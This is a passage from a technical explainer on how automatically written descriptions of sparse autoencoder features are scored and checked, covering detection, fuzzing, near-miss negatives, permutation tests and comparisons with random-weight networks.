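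The researchers got essentially the same results when they repeated the test with real broader categories, which may resemble explainers' errors more closely than random extra labels do. They also checked the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one class. They used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description, then measured how well it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. Recall got 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling got 0.66.

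Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing the two tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both, but it changes a good deal with a neuron's average activation, which has nothing to do with the quality of the description.

### How much the score depends on the set-up

The same feature can get quite different scores even when the metric is fixed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores varied when they changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the corpus, the random sample of activating snippets, the explainer model or the wording of the finished description. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment.

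To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC close to 1 means that each feature keeps about the same score in every set-up, while an ICC close to 0 means that a feature's score in one set-up barely helps predict its score in another. The researchers count values below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

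| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of activating snippets | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a description is phrased, but they depend heavily on which activating snippets are sampled. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. Averaging hides this variation. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora as different as Wikipedia and computer code.

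Some of this variation may be genuine. A feature for legal terms should behave differently on computer code, though that wouldn't explain why scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two corpora of general text. The explainer also writes a new description for each sample of snippets, which may be better or worse than the last. The food feature's two descriptions, for example, deserved their very different detection scores. Still, van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions were similar by text-similarity measures even when their scores differed widely. This suggests that changes in the descriptions don't fully explain the variation, although such measures may miss the difference between a slightly too broad phrase and a correct one.

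Fuzzing did worst overall. Its scores changed even when a paraphrase kept the same meaning, and the researchers advise against relying on it alone. EleutherAI had already noticed in 2024 that its scorer failed completely to recognise wrongly marked snippets, possibly because the task was too hard. However, the ICC could also be low because nearly all features get similar fuzzing scores. The variance between features would then be small, and even modest noise would push the ICC towards zero.

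One detection score from one sample is weak evidence for or against a vague description. If a specific label scores 0.70 and a vague one 0.62, different snippets could easily reverse the order. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random samples and reporting how well the scores agree. They used a single scorer model and one layer of each language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other pipelines.

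### Negatives that resemble the activating text

A pipeline can make a small test much harder by replacing random inactive snippets with near-miss negatives. For the "stop" feature, activating snippets might include "I can't stop thinking about it" and "please don't stop on my account". Near misses could be "we waited at the bus stop", "the rain should stop by evening" and "she told him to stop shouting".

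Suppose the test has the same 50 activating snippets as before and 20 near misses that all contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't" before it. If the scorer applies each description perfectly, the balanced accuracies are as follows.

| Description | With 20 random negatives | With 20 near-miss negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "various verbs and function words" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
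| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(The random negatives are assumed to contain no "stop", as would usually be the case.) With near misses, only the correct description gets a perfect score, and "stop" falls from first place to last. Plain accuracy would still be a poor guide, because all three wrong descriptions would get 71% on the near misses even though they are wrong in different ways.

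The description "stop" would help a reader far more than "various verbs and function words", but the two score differently only on random negatives. A pipeline should therefore test descriptions on both near misses and random text, and report the two scores separately. A description is too broad if it scores 0.5 on near misses and 1.0 on random text, and probably null if it scores 0.5 on both.

Researchers have proposed several ways to find near misses automatically. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negative sentences by similarity, because close negatives are more likely to show that an explanation is wrong. They also introduce a new explainer, and they report that existing methods tend to produce overly broad explanations and that this evaluation exposes the methods' biases.

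EleutherAI used the SAE to find near misses. For each feature, it found the ten others with the most similar decoder directions and used the ten texts that most strongly activated each of them as negatives. Balanced accuracy in the detection task fell from over 80% to about chance, then rose again when the negatives came from less similar features.

The drop is weaker evidence that most descriptions are too broad than it looks, because the experiment had a flaw that EleutherAI points out. Similar features are often active on the same text, and the researchers didn't remove those cases. Some of the supposed negatives therefore activated the feature, and the test counted a correct "yes" on them as a mistake. If a share c of the negatives activate the feature, even a perfect description applied perfectly has a balanced accuracy of only 1 − c/2, or 0.8 when c is 40%. A correct description would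 fall to chance only if nearly every negative activated the feature. Shared activations could account for much of the drop, but overly broad descriptions or a scorer that struggles with similar texts probably contributed too. Checking the feature's own activation on each negative would show how much of the drop comes from shared activations, and it takes little compute because it doesn't involve the scorer.

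### The discrimination score

McCann builds this check into the score proposed for descriptions that many features share. For a feature f, one first finds the k features that are most often active on the same texts, measured by IoU. For each such neighbour g, one then samples pairs of texts. One text, t⁺, activates f but not g. The other, t⁻, activates g but not f. A language model acting as judge reads the description of f and gives each text a probability, J(t), that f is active on it. The score is

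S(f) = (1/k) Σ P[ J(t⁺) > J(t⁻) ]

where the sum runs over the k neighbours, and P is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that really activates f.

Suppose that four of the eight closest neighbours of the "stop" feature respond to "stop" in other phrases, and the other four respond to "don't" or "can't" before other verbs. Given only the description "stop", the judge can't choose between "please don't stop" and "the bus stop", so it performs at chance on the first four neighbours. It gets every pair right for the other four because their texts don't contain "stop". The score is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0.75. The full description would score 1, and a null description would score 0.5.

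As written, the formula gives no credit when the judge assigns both texts the same probability. A judge may well do this when the description fits both equally well, so a null description could score close to 0 instead of the 0.5 that McCann expects. Counting a tie as half, as AUC does, would fix this.

McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs for each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. The multiple depends on what counts as a detection score. The 32 pairs contain 64 texts, slightly fewer than the 70 snippets in EleutherAI's detection task. EleutherAI's scorer handles five snippets per call, so its task takes 14 calls, and scoring the 64 texts one at a time would take between four and five times as many. Some texts could also be used for more than one neighbour, which would reduce the number of calls further.

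McCann points out that testing on near-miss sentences penalises descriptions that fit too much text in general, while the discrimination score, which uses neighbouring features, penalises descriptions that don't separate a feature from particular other features. McCann hasn't yet run the discrimination score on any descriptions, so we don't know how much it would change existing rankings.

### What these negatives can't do

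The result depends on how similarity is measured. For the snippet "I can't stop eating these crisps", a measure based on topic might return "I could eat a whole bag of crisps", while a measure based on wording might return "stop eating these crisps". Only the second contains "stop", so if all 20 near misses came from the topic-based measure, the description "stop" would again get a perfect score. A description that passes could therefore still have errors that its negatives can't reveal.

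The discrimination score has the same problem. McCann notes that one could also choose neighbours by decoder direction or by how similar their texts are, and that each choice would give different scores. McCann expects the descriptions to keep roughly the same ranking, but hasn't tested this.

Near-duplicate features can also make a good description score poorly. If two features both respond to plural nouns and differ only in a few weak, noisy activations, the comparison can use only the texts where they disagree. No description could predict those disagreements, so "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against that neighbour even if it were the best possible description of both. If the two features were active on exactly the same texts, there would be no pairs to sample, and the comparison would have to leave that neighbour out.

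A near-miss score also doesn't estimate precision. The 20 sentences with "stop" were chosen because they are difficult, and the test doesn't measure how often such sentences occur in ordinary text. If "stop" followed "don't" or "can't" 95% of the time, the description "stop" would be nearly perfect in practice but would still score 0.5 on those 20 sentences.

A more direct way to estimate precision is to have a language model write texts that fit the description and count how many activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, asking for ten texts each, and a significant share of the descriptions produced no activating text. The test works well for catching descriptions that are too broad, because a model told only to write sentences with "stop" is unlikely to put "don't" before it every time. But the model may favour one kind of sentence and leave out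 others. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two as an F1 score.

Finally, a near-miss test can give a correct description a low score because the scorer applies it badly. Given "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", a scorer might accept any sentence with "stop" and a negation nearby, such as "he wouldn't stop". If it wrongly accepted 8 of the 20 near misses, the description's balanced accuracy would be 0.8, no better than that of "'stop' after 'don't'". The risk is greater for patterns that language models are bad at recognising, such as a token's last letter.

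EleutherAI found that larger scorers give different scores to the same descriptions, so a low score on near misses is worth checking with a stronger scorer before rejecting the description. If the score rises, the first scorer caused the low score. If it doesn't, a person can read the near misses that the scorer accepted and check whether they fit the description. If they do, as "the bus stop" fits "stop", the description has to change.

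## Testing whether there is a pattern at all

If a description keeps failing, the explainer may have missed a real pattern, or the feature's activating text may have no pattern to describe. Rewriting the description helps only in the first case.

Statisticians start with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, and check whether the data rule it out. Automatic descriptions involve three null hypotheses that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

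| Null hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|
| The description carries no information about this feature. | Score it beside other features' descriptions, and beside rules that ignore the description. |
| The activating text has no pattern that a reader could find. | Ask a judge to pick the odd snippet out, or compare the feature with randomly chosen tokens. |
| The pattern comes from the text, and the network didn't learn it. | Run the same pipeline on a network with random weights. |

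Gemma's food feature had a clear pattern in its text, but its description about prepositions and articles was almost uninformative. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it can still have a feature with an obvious pattern and an informative label, such as one that is active only on the word "vegetables" and is correctly labelled "vegetables".

### Descriptions borrowed from other features

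The simplest check on a description is to give the scorer another feature's description and keep the snippets the same. If the score doesn't fall, the original description contributed nothing to it. To test a single feature, one can borrow m descriptions at random and count how many of them, b, score at least as well as the original. The p-value is the probability that the original would rank this high if it were no better than a random pick:

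p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If 2 of 99 borrowed descriptions do as well as the original, p is 0.03.

Chen ran a version of this check on 49 features of GPT-2 small, using one borrowed description for each. The scorers simulated activations on 64-token windows of ordinary web text. One scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of generating text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when it used the features' own descriptions and 0.013 when it used borrowed ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The feature's own description did better than the borrowed one for 46 of the 49 features with Jev and for 41 with Llama.

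These averages show that the descriptions as a group carry information, but some individual descriptions could still carry none. If 90% of a set scored 0.8 in detection and the other 10% scored 0.5, the average would be 0.77, far above the 0.5 that borrowed descriptions would get. Finding the uninformative descriptions requires a comparison for each feature.

The borrowed descriptions should come from a varied set of features. In the hand-labelled set where 14% of the features are labelled "plural nouns", a borrowed description would often be correct, and a good original would do no better. The test is also easy to pass, because with enough snippets even a description with a lift of 1.5 would beat nearly all borrowed ones.

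### Rules that ignore the description

The way a pipeline builds its test data can reveal the right answers. Chen looked for such clues in the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The results come from 1,001 runs, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each run has 20 activating snippets and 5 inactive ones, with some tokens marked in every snippet.

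Neuronpedia cuts each activating snippet to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In the inactive snippets, its code appears to mark the same few positions, which almost never include the ninth. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used both.

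The number of marks also reveals which snippets are activating. Activating snippets have 1.9 marks on average, because the code marks only tokens that reach 30% of the snippet's highest activation. Inactive snippets have 3.6, because the code bases their number on all active tokens and rounds up. A rule that only counts marks scores 0.969.

Other pipelines have similar problems. Chen built fuzzing items with the current version of Delphi and found that Delphi marks one position in every negative but in only 4.3% of the activating snippets. A rule that answers yes whenever that position is unmarked scores 0.978. OpenAI's 2023 data lists each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, although GPT-4 wasn't given the order.

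The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens Neuronpedia marked. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen recreated them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in inactive snippets were at random positions instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks are.

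The scorers also showed little sign of using the position of the marks. For each scorer that Chen examined, the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 snippets, and the scorers rarely followed the rule on those. They tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have used the count, or scoring and counting may both work better on features with sharply defined activations.

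Chen didn't find that the giveaways change which features score best. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on the windows of web text, but the two sets of scores ranked the 49 features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). A test with rules fixed in advance did not show that the peak's position had reordered the features. But on artificial data, the same test detected reordering reliably only when the peak's position made up about 70% of the score, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

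Chen recommends counting a score as evidence for a description only if it beats every description-free rule on the same items and falls when the descriptions are shuffled. The first condition seems too strict as a test of whether a description is null. On Neuronpedia's snippets, predicting activity on the centre token alone gives a correlation of about 0.72, well above Jev's 0.478, yet Jev's results on the web text show that it was using the descriptions. Shuffling changes the description but leaves every giveaway in the items, so a drop in the score must come from the description. The description-free rules are more useful for interpreting the score. For example, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is unimpressive on items where counting marks gets 0.97.

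The giveaways do more harm if someone trains a scorer on this data. Chen trained a small text model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens are active. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 for the same model trained without descriptions. On the web text, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

How much a rule can gain from the marks alone has an upper limit:

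balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between how often any set of mark patterns occurs in activating snippets and how often it occurs in negatives. If the only difference is that the centre token is marked in 95% of activating snippets and 5% of negatives, TV is 0.9 and the best possible rule scores 0.95. If marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5 on average. Chen suggests making the distributions match by copying the marks for each negative from a randomly chosen activating snippet of the same length, but hasn't tried it. Chen did try cutting the text at random offsets, which removed the advantage of the centre position and lowered the centre-token rule's correlation to 0.003.

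### Picking the odd snippet out

If a description is no better than borrowed ones, the explainer may have missed a pattern in the activating text, or there may be none. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test for a pattern without using a description. They show a judge five snippets of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

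The test marks the active tokens in the four activating snippets. In the intruder, it marks randomly chosen tokens, about as many as are marked in the activating snippets on average. All four activating snippets in a trial come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the researchers can compare strong activations with weak ones.

The researchers did the task themselves for 105 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They picked the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the activating snippets came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

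Language models can do most of this judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy across the features. On a smaller set of 40 features, the correlation between two people was 0.87, though each feature had only three to five trials. The people usually found the intruder more often than Claude did, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so a weak judge could make nearly every feature look patternless.

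Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human accuracy on the odd-one-out task, about the same as a language model doing that task (0.75). The correlation for detection scores was only 0.48. For ranking a large set of features, a pipeline that already has fuzzing scores may therefore gain little from a separate odd-one-out test. The test is more useful for a single feature with a poor description. If the judge finds the intruder 80% of the time but the description scores 0.5, the explainer missed a pattern and should be run again with different snippets. If the judge is also at chance, the feature's promoted tokens are a better place to look for a pattern.

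A small text-comparison model can replace the judge and needs fairly little compute. The score reflects whether an activating snippet is closer to other activating snippets than to inactive ones. The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the model on snippets with marked tokens, and about 0.42 without that training.

Clearer patterns take fewer trials to detect. With 20 trials, a judge who is guessing would be right four times on average and would have only a 3% chance of being right eight or more times, so a score of 40% is reasonable evidence of a pattern. With 100 trials, a score of 28% is enough. Testing many features requires a stricter threshold, because a test with a 5% false positive rate would pass about 6,500 of 131,000 patternless features.

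A pattern that passes the test may be too broad to be useful. If a feature is active only on nouns, a judge could often identify the intruder because its marks include words like "of" and "quickly". Paulo and Belrose match the number of marks but not their spacing, so the judge could also use spacing to identify the intruder. If a feature is usually active on three tokens in a row, three scattered marks would stand out whatever the text was about.

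A low score shows only that this judge found no pattern in these snippets, and the feature may still have one. A judge would probably miss the pattern in a feature that is active wherever "she" is a likely next word, or in one that depends on position in a document.

The same design can show whether a feature's pattern changes with activation strength. Paulo and Belrose used five snippets that all activated the feature, with the intruder taken from a different part of the activation range. When the intruder was among the weakest activations and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. With the roles reversed, it was right about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. Apparently the strongest snippets have enough in common for a weak one to stand out, but the weak ones are too varied to make a strong one noticeable. If every feature had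 a single meaning and was simply on or off, both figures would be close to 20%.

### A permutation test with randomly chosen tokens

An explainer can write a plausible description even when there is nothing to describe. To find out how well such descriptions score, one can run the pipeline on artificial features that are active on randomly chosen tokens, as often as the real feature is. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with people when they included random sets of sentences in their BERT experiment. A permutation test for a whole pipeline would have these steps:

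1. Record where and how strongly the real feature is active in each document of the corpus.
2. Create an artificial feature by moving each document's record to another randomly chosen document of the same length. If tokens 40 and 41 were active in a recipe, tokens 40 and 41 might now be active in a court ruling.
3. Select snippets for the artificial feature, have the explainer describe it, and score the description on snippets that the explainer didn't see. The prompts, models and number of snippets should be the same as for the real feature.
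4. Repeat with many artificial features and count how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value follows from the same formula as for borrowed descriptions.

Moving whole records preserves the firing rate, the activation strengths and the spacing between active tokens, whereas marking each token independently would preserve only the firing rate. Real features are often active on several neighbouring tokens, and both the explainer and the scorer might respond to a difference in spacing.

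Moving the active positions within the same document would be a mistake for a feature that follows a topic. The food feature's artificial counterparts would still be active in text about food, so the explainer could describe them correctly and the real feature would have no advantage over them.

With 50 activating and 20 inactive test snippets, a scorer that guesses at random averages a balanced accuracy of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.066. About one patternless feature in 20 would therefore score above 0.61 by luck. The artificial features give a better estimate of this threshold because their scores also reflect the explainer's and scorer's systematic tendencies.

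Features with similar firing rates and spacing can share artificial counterparts, which lowers the cost. If a pipeline sorts features into ten groups and creates 1,000 artificial features for each group, describing and fuzzing all 10,000 would cost about $70 at the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2025. Doing the same for the 131,000 real features of one SAE would cost about $920.

A feature that fails this test might still have a pattern that the explainer missed. Using odd-one-out accuracy instead of the description's score, for both the real and artificial features, removes the explainer from the test. A feature that depends only on position in the document would fail either version, because moving a record to another document doesn't change the positions.

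The artificial features also show what kinds of descriptions the explainer writes when there is no pattern to find. If a real feature's description resembles these, that is a reason to distrust the description.

### The same pipeline on networks with random weights

Even a clear pattern may not be something that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared features from trained and untrained networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

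- The trained model.
- A model with random numbers for all its weights. The numbers have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace.
- A model with random weights that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the trained unembedding.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers as the input vector each time a token occurs. The word "dog" then has a different vector at every occurrence.

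The researchers trained SAEs on each version and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 features per SAE. Fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and randomised models, and close to chance for the noise control. Among the smallest models, randomised versions scored somewhat lower than trained ones, but the gap was narrower for larger models.

The appendix lists 16 randomly sampled features for each version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table gives their average fuzzing score, measured as AUC, and their average token entropy. Token entropy is 0 if all of a feature's activation is on one token and rises as the activation spreads over different tokens.

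| Version of the model | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| All weights random | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With 16 features per version, the small differences between the first four scores are not meaningful. The difference in entropy is more informative. Features of randomised networks are mostly active on one token or a few in every layer, whereas features in the later layers of the trained network are active on a wider range of tokens.

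In the noise control, where there is no pattern to find, all 16 of the explainer's descriptions are lists of word classes or punctuation. One, which scored 0.497, begins "Various tokens including articles, conjunctions, prepositions, nouns, and adjectives" and goes on to mention "no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out", which is nearly a report that there is no pattern. Others begin "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions" (0.532), "Articles, prepositions, common words, and punctuation marks" (0.525) and "A diverse set of tokens" (0.543).

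These scores also suggest that Llama didn't rely on the giveaways in fuzzing data. Heap and colleagues based their evaluation on Delphi, where Chen found that the marks on tokens can reveal the answer. If Llama had relied on those marks, the noise control would also have scored above chance, and it didn't. However, the version of Delphi that Heap and colleagues used may have marked tokens differently.

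A description like those of the noise control doesn't prove that a feature has no pattern. One feature in layer 28 of the trained model is described as "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the description goes on to mention function words, articles, prefixes and suffixes. But all five of the feature's listed snippets are about Procter & Gamble, which a judge in an odd-one-out test would probably notice at once.

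### Why random networks get good descriptions

Many descriptions from the randomised networks are both specific and true. One feature's description, that the word "vegetables" appears consistently across the examples, scored 0.960. Descriptions of two other features, one about the ampersand and one about the word "record", scored 1.000 and 0.969.

An untrained network can have such features because it still gives every token a fixed input vector. The vector for "vegetables" may be random, but it is the same at every occurrence. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, which preserves much of the original vector in later layers. The activations for "vegetables" therefore resemble one another more than they resemble those for other words. An SAE that must reconstruct activations from a few units can do so efficiently by using one unit for "vegetables".

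Multiplying by random weights doesn't destroy this structure. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many:

x = Dz

D contains all the directions, and z is a list of numbers, nearly all zero, that shows which directions are present and how strongly. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z stays the same, so the same few items are present. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks with such functions preserve this sparse structure and may even increase it, but they don't know which effect explains their main result.

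In the noise control, "vegetables" gets a new vector each time it occurs, so its occurrences share nothing that an SAE could use. This explains why trained weights didn't help the noise control, while untrained networks with fixed token vectors did well.

The comparison with random networks therefore helps test whether a feature reveals what a network learned, but it doesn't detect null descriptions. "Vegetables" is an excellent description of a feature even though the network never learned that feature. The feature active on Procter & Gamble text has a nearly useless description, even though it comes from a trained network. A high score for a feature active on a single word is little evidence that the feature reveals something learned, because an untrained network could have produced it.

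A description that scores well on a feature with high token entropy is better evidence of a real pattern. Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained model. For example, a layer 16 feature described partly as words related to death, mourning and memorials has an entropy of 0.544 and a score of 0.867. High entropy alone isn't enough, since the noise control had the highest entropy.

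The similarity between trained and random networks may also be partly specific to language, where a single word often stands for a concept. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so no single move in the input text identifies it.

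Their results cover one family of models and one explainer. They claim that average scores can't show whether SAEs find anything learned in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing learned.

### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. Their comparison tests whether high scores depend on what the SAE learned. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, with three kinds of restricted SAE:

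- In the frozen decoder SAE, each feature keeps a random decoder direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.
- In the frozen encoder SAE, the encoder weights that determine which text activates each feature stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

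The restricted SAEs had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The two kinds were also close on two tests of practical use. In sparse probing, which measures how well individual features correspond to known concepts, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. In causal editing, which changes features to alter what the model outputs, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The interpretability figures come from a single training run, so it's unclear whether the 0.03 gap between them is real.

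Some of these SAEs are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can combine 0.8 times its random start with 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a similarity of 0.6 allows a great deal of learning. In the SAEs with a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn which text should activate each feature, and descriptions of activating text depend on the encoder.

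The frozen encoder is the fairest comparison for such descriptions. It can still have readable features because the trained model gives similar texts similar activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found readable patterns when they tested random directions in BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation vector combined about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200, and each SAE had 3,200 units. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

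An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with units that mostly don't match the components that produced those activations. Such a unit could still be active on recognisable text and get a description that scores higher than borrowed ones. The description would be accurate about where the unit is active, but the unit might not correspond to anything the network represents separately.

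## Descriptions that are tested and revised before they are accepted

Most pipelines write a description, score it and store both. A pipeline can instead test the description and use any failures to correct it before storing anything. These tests need text relevant to that description, and the quickest way to get it is to have a language model write it.

### Writing text to fit a description

EleutherAI and Gur-Arieh et al. scored finished descriptions with generation tests. In these tests, a language model writes texts from the description alone, and the researcher measures the feature's response to them. For the description "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", the model might write "I can't stop humming that tune".

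Vague descriptions do badly on this test. Suppose a feature is active on one snippet in 2,000, and its description fits every activating snippet and half of all other text. That description can score 0.75 in a detection test. But only about one in 1,000 of the texts that fit it activates the feature, so a batch of ten would almost always contain no activating text. Dense features are an exception, because they are active on most texts whatever the description. Their count needs to be compared with the count for ordinary text.

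The language model can also write texts that fall just outside the description, such as "I won't stop humming that tune". The feature's response to these texts is not known in advance, unlike its response to near-miss negatives from a corpus, which are selected from texts where the feature is inactive. The description is too narrow if the feature is active on "won't stop", and too broad or wrong if the feature is inactive on "can't stop".

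Ten texts give only a rough estimate. If none of them activates the feature, the true share of texts that activate it could still be as high as about a quarter. A low count may mean either that the description is wrong or that the feature is unreliable.

### Telling a bad description from a bad feature

Puri and colleagues designed FADE to find out which of the two is at fault. It has four measures, and a language model does the writing and rating they require.

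Clarity is a generation test. It compares the feature's activations on texts written from the description with its activations on random texts from a corpus:

Clarity = | 2 × P(written text activates more strongly than random text) − 1 |

P is the share of all pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. If 90 of 100 pairs meet this condition, Clarity is |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8. Taking the absolute value lets neurons that represent a concept by a low activation score high too. It also creates a problem for SAE features, which are often exactly zero on both texts. The printed formula doesn't count ties, so a feature that is inactive on every text would get |0 − 1| = 1, a perfect score. Counting each tie as half would give 0, and the published software may already do this.

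Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing text. Puri and colleagues sample texts from different levels of the feature's activation, and the language model rates each text as expressing the description "not at all", "partly" or "clearly". They drop the texts rated "partly" and compare the other two groups, which is sensible because the middle ratings are the least reliable. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated "not at all" and 79% of those it rated "clearly", but on only 45% of those it rated "partly".

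Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the strongest activations all fit the description. It is an average precision with the usual roles reversed, because Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a classifier of the concept. Their precision is the share of strongly activating texts that fit the description, so it corresponds to what earlier sections called recall. Like recall, it doesn't penalize a description for being too broad, and a description that fits every text gets a Purity of 1.

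Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept:

Faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations at zero and in 55% at the best setting, Faithfulness is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. For "various function words", R₀ would be 1, so the measure would be undefined.

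Together, the scores can indicate why a description does poorly. The feature for "under someone's belt", described as "belt", has high Responsiveness and Purity but low Clarity. The texts that activate it mention belts, but new texts about belts don't activate it, so the problem is the description. Another feature responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both Clarity and Purity, and no short description could do much better. For a third feature, the description correctly names the main trigger but omits others, which lowers Purity.

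Low Purity alone therefore doesn't show whether the problem is the description or the feature. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated triggers as long as its description names all of them. If adding the missing triggers to the description raises Purity, the description was incomplete. If the remaining activations have nothing in common, the problem is the feature.

### Features that stay inactive on similar text

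A feature can also be tested without a description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 snippets that activate a feature and had it write ten similar new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. If the snippets show the pattern clearly enough for a language model to imitate, this share is roughly the precision that a perfect description would have.

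The study started with 10,000 features from an SAE with a million units, trained on Gemma 2 2B. It kept only features that had at least 15 activating snippets in two million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of those snippets after they were cut to about 21 tokens. The 2,061 remaining features were probably simpler than average, and most had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less.

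Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as a majority, which the figures don't support. Even the 6% may be too high, because if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still activate on five or fewer of ten independent texts by chance. Under the same assumption, fewer than one feature would be expected to score 0.2 or below, so chance can't explain the 23 that did.

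To check whether the new texts resembled the snippets closely enough, people rated 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which ones had failed. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real snippets, compared with 83% of a control group of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

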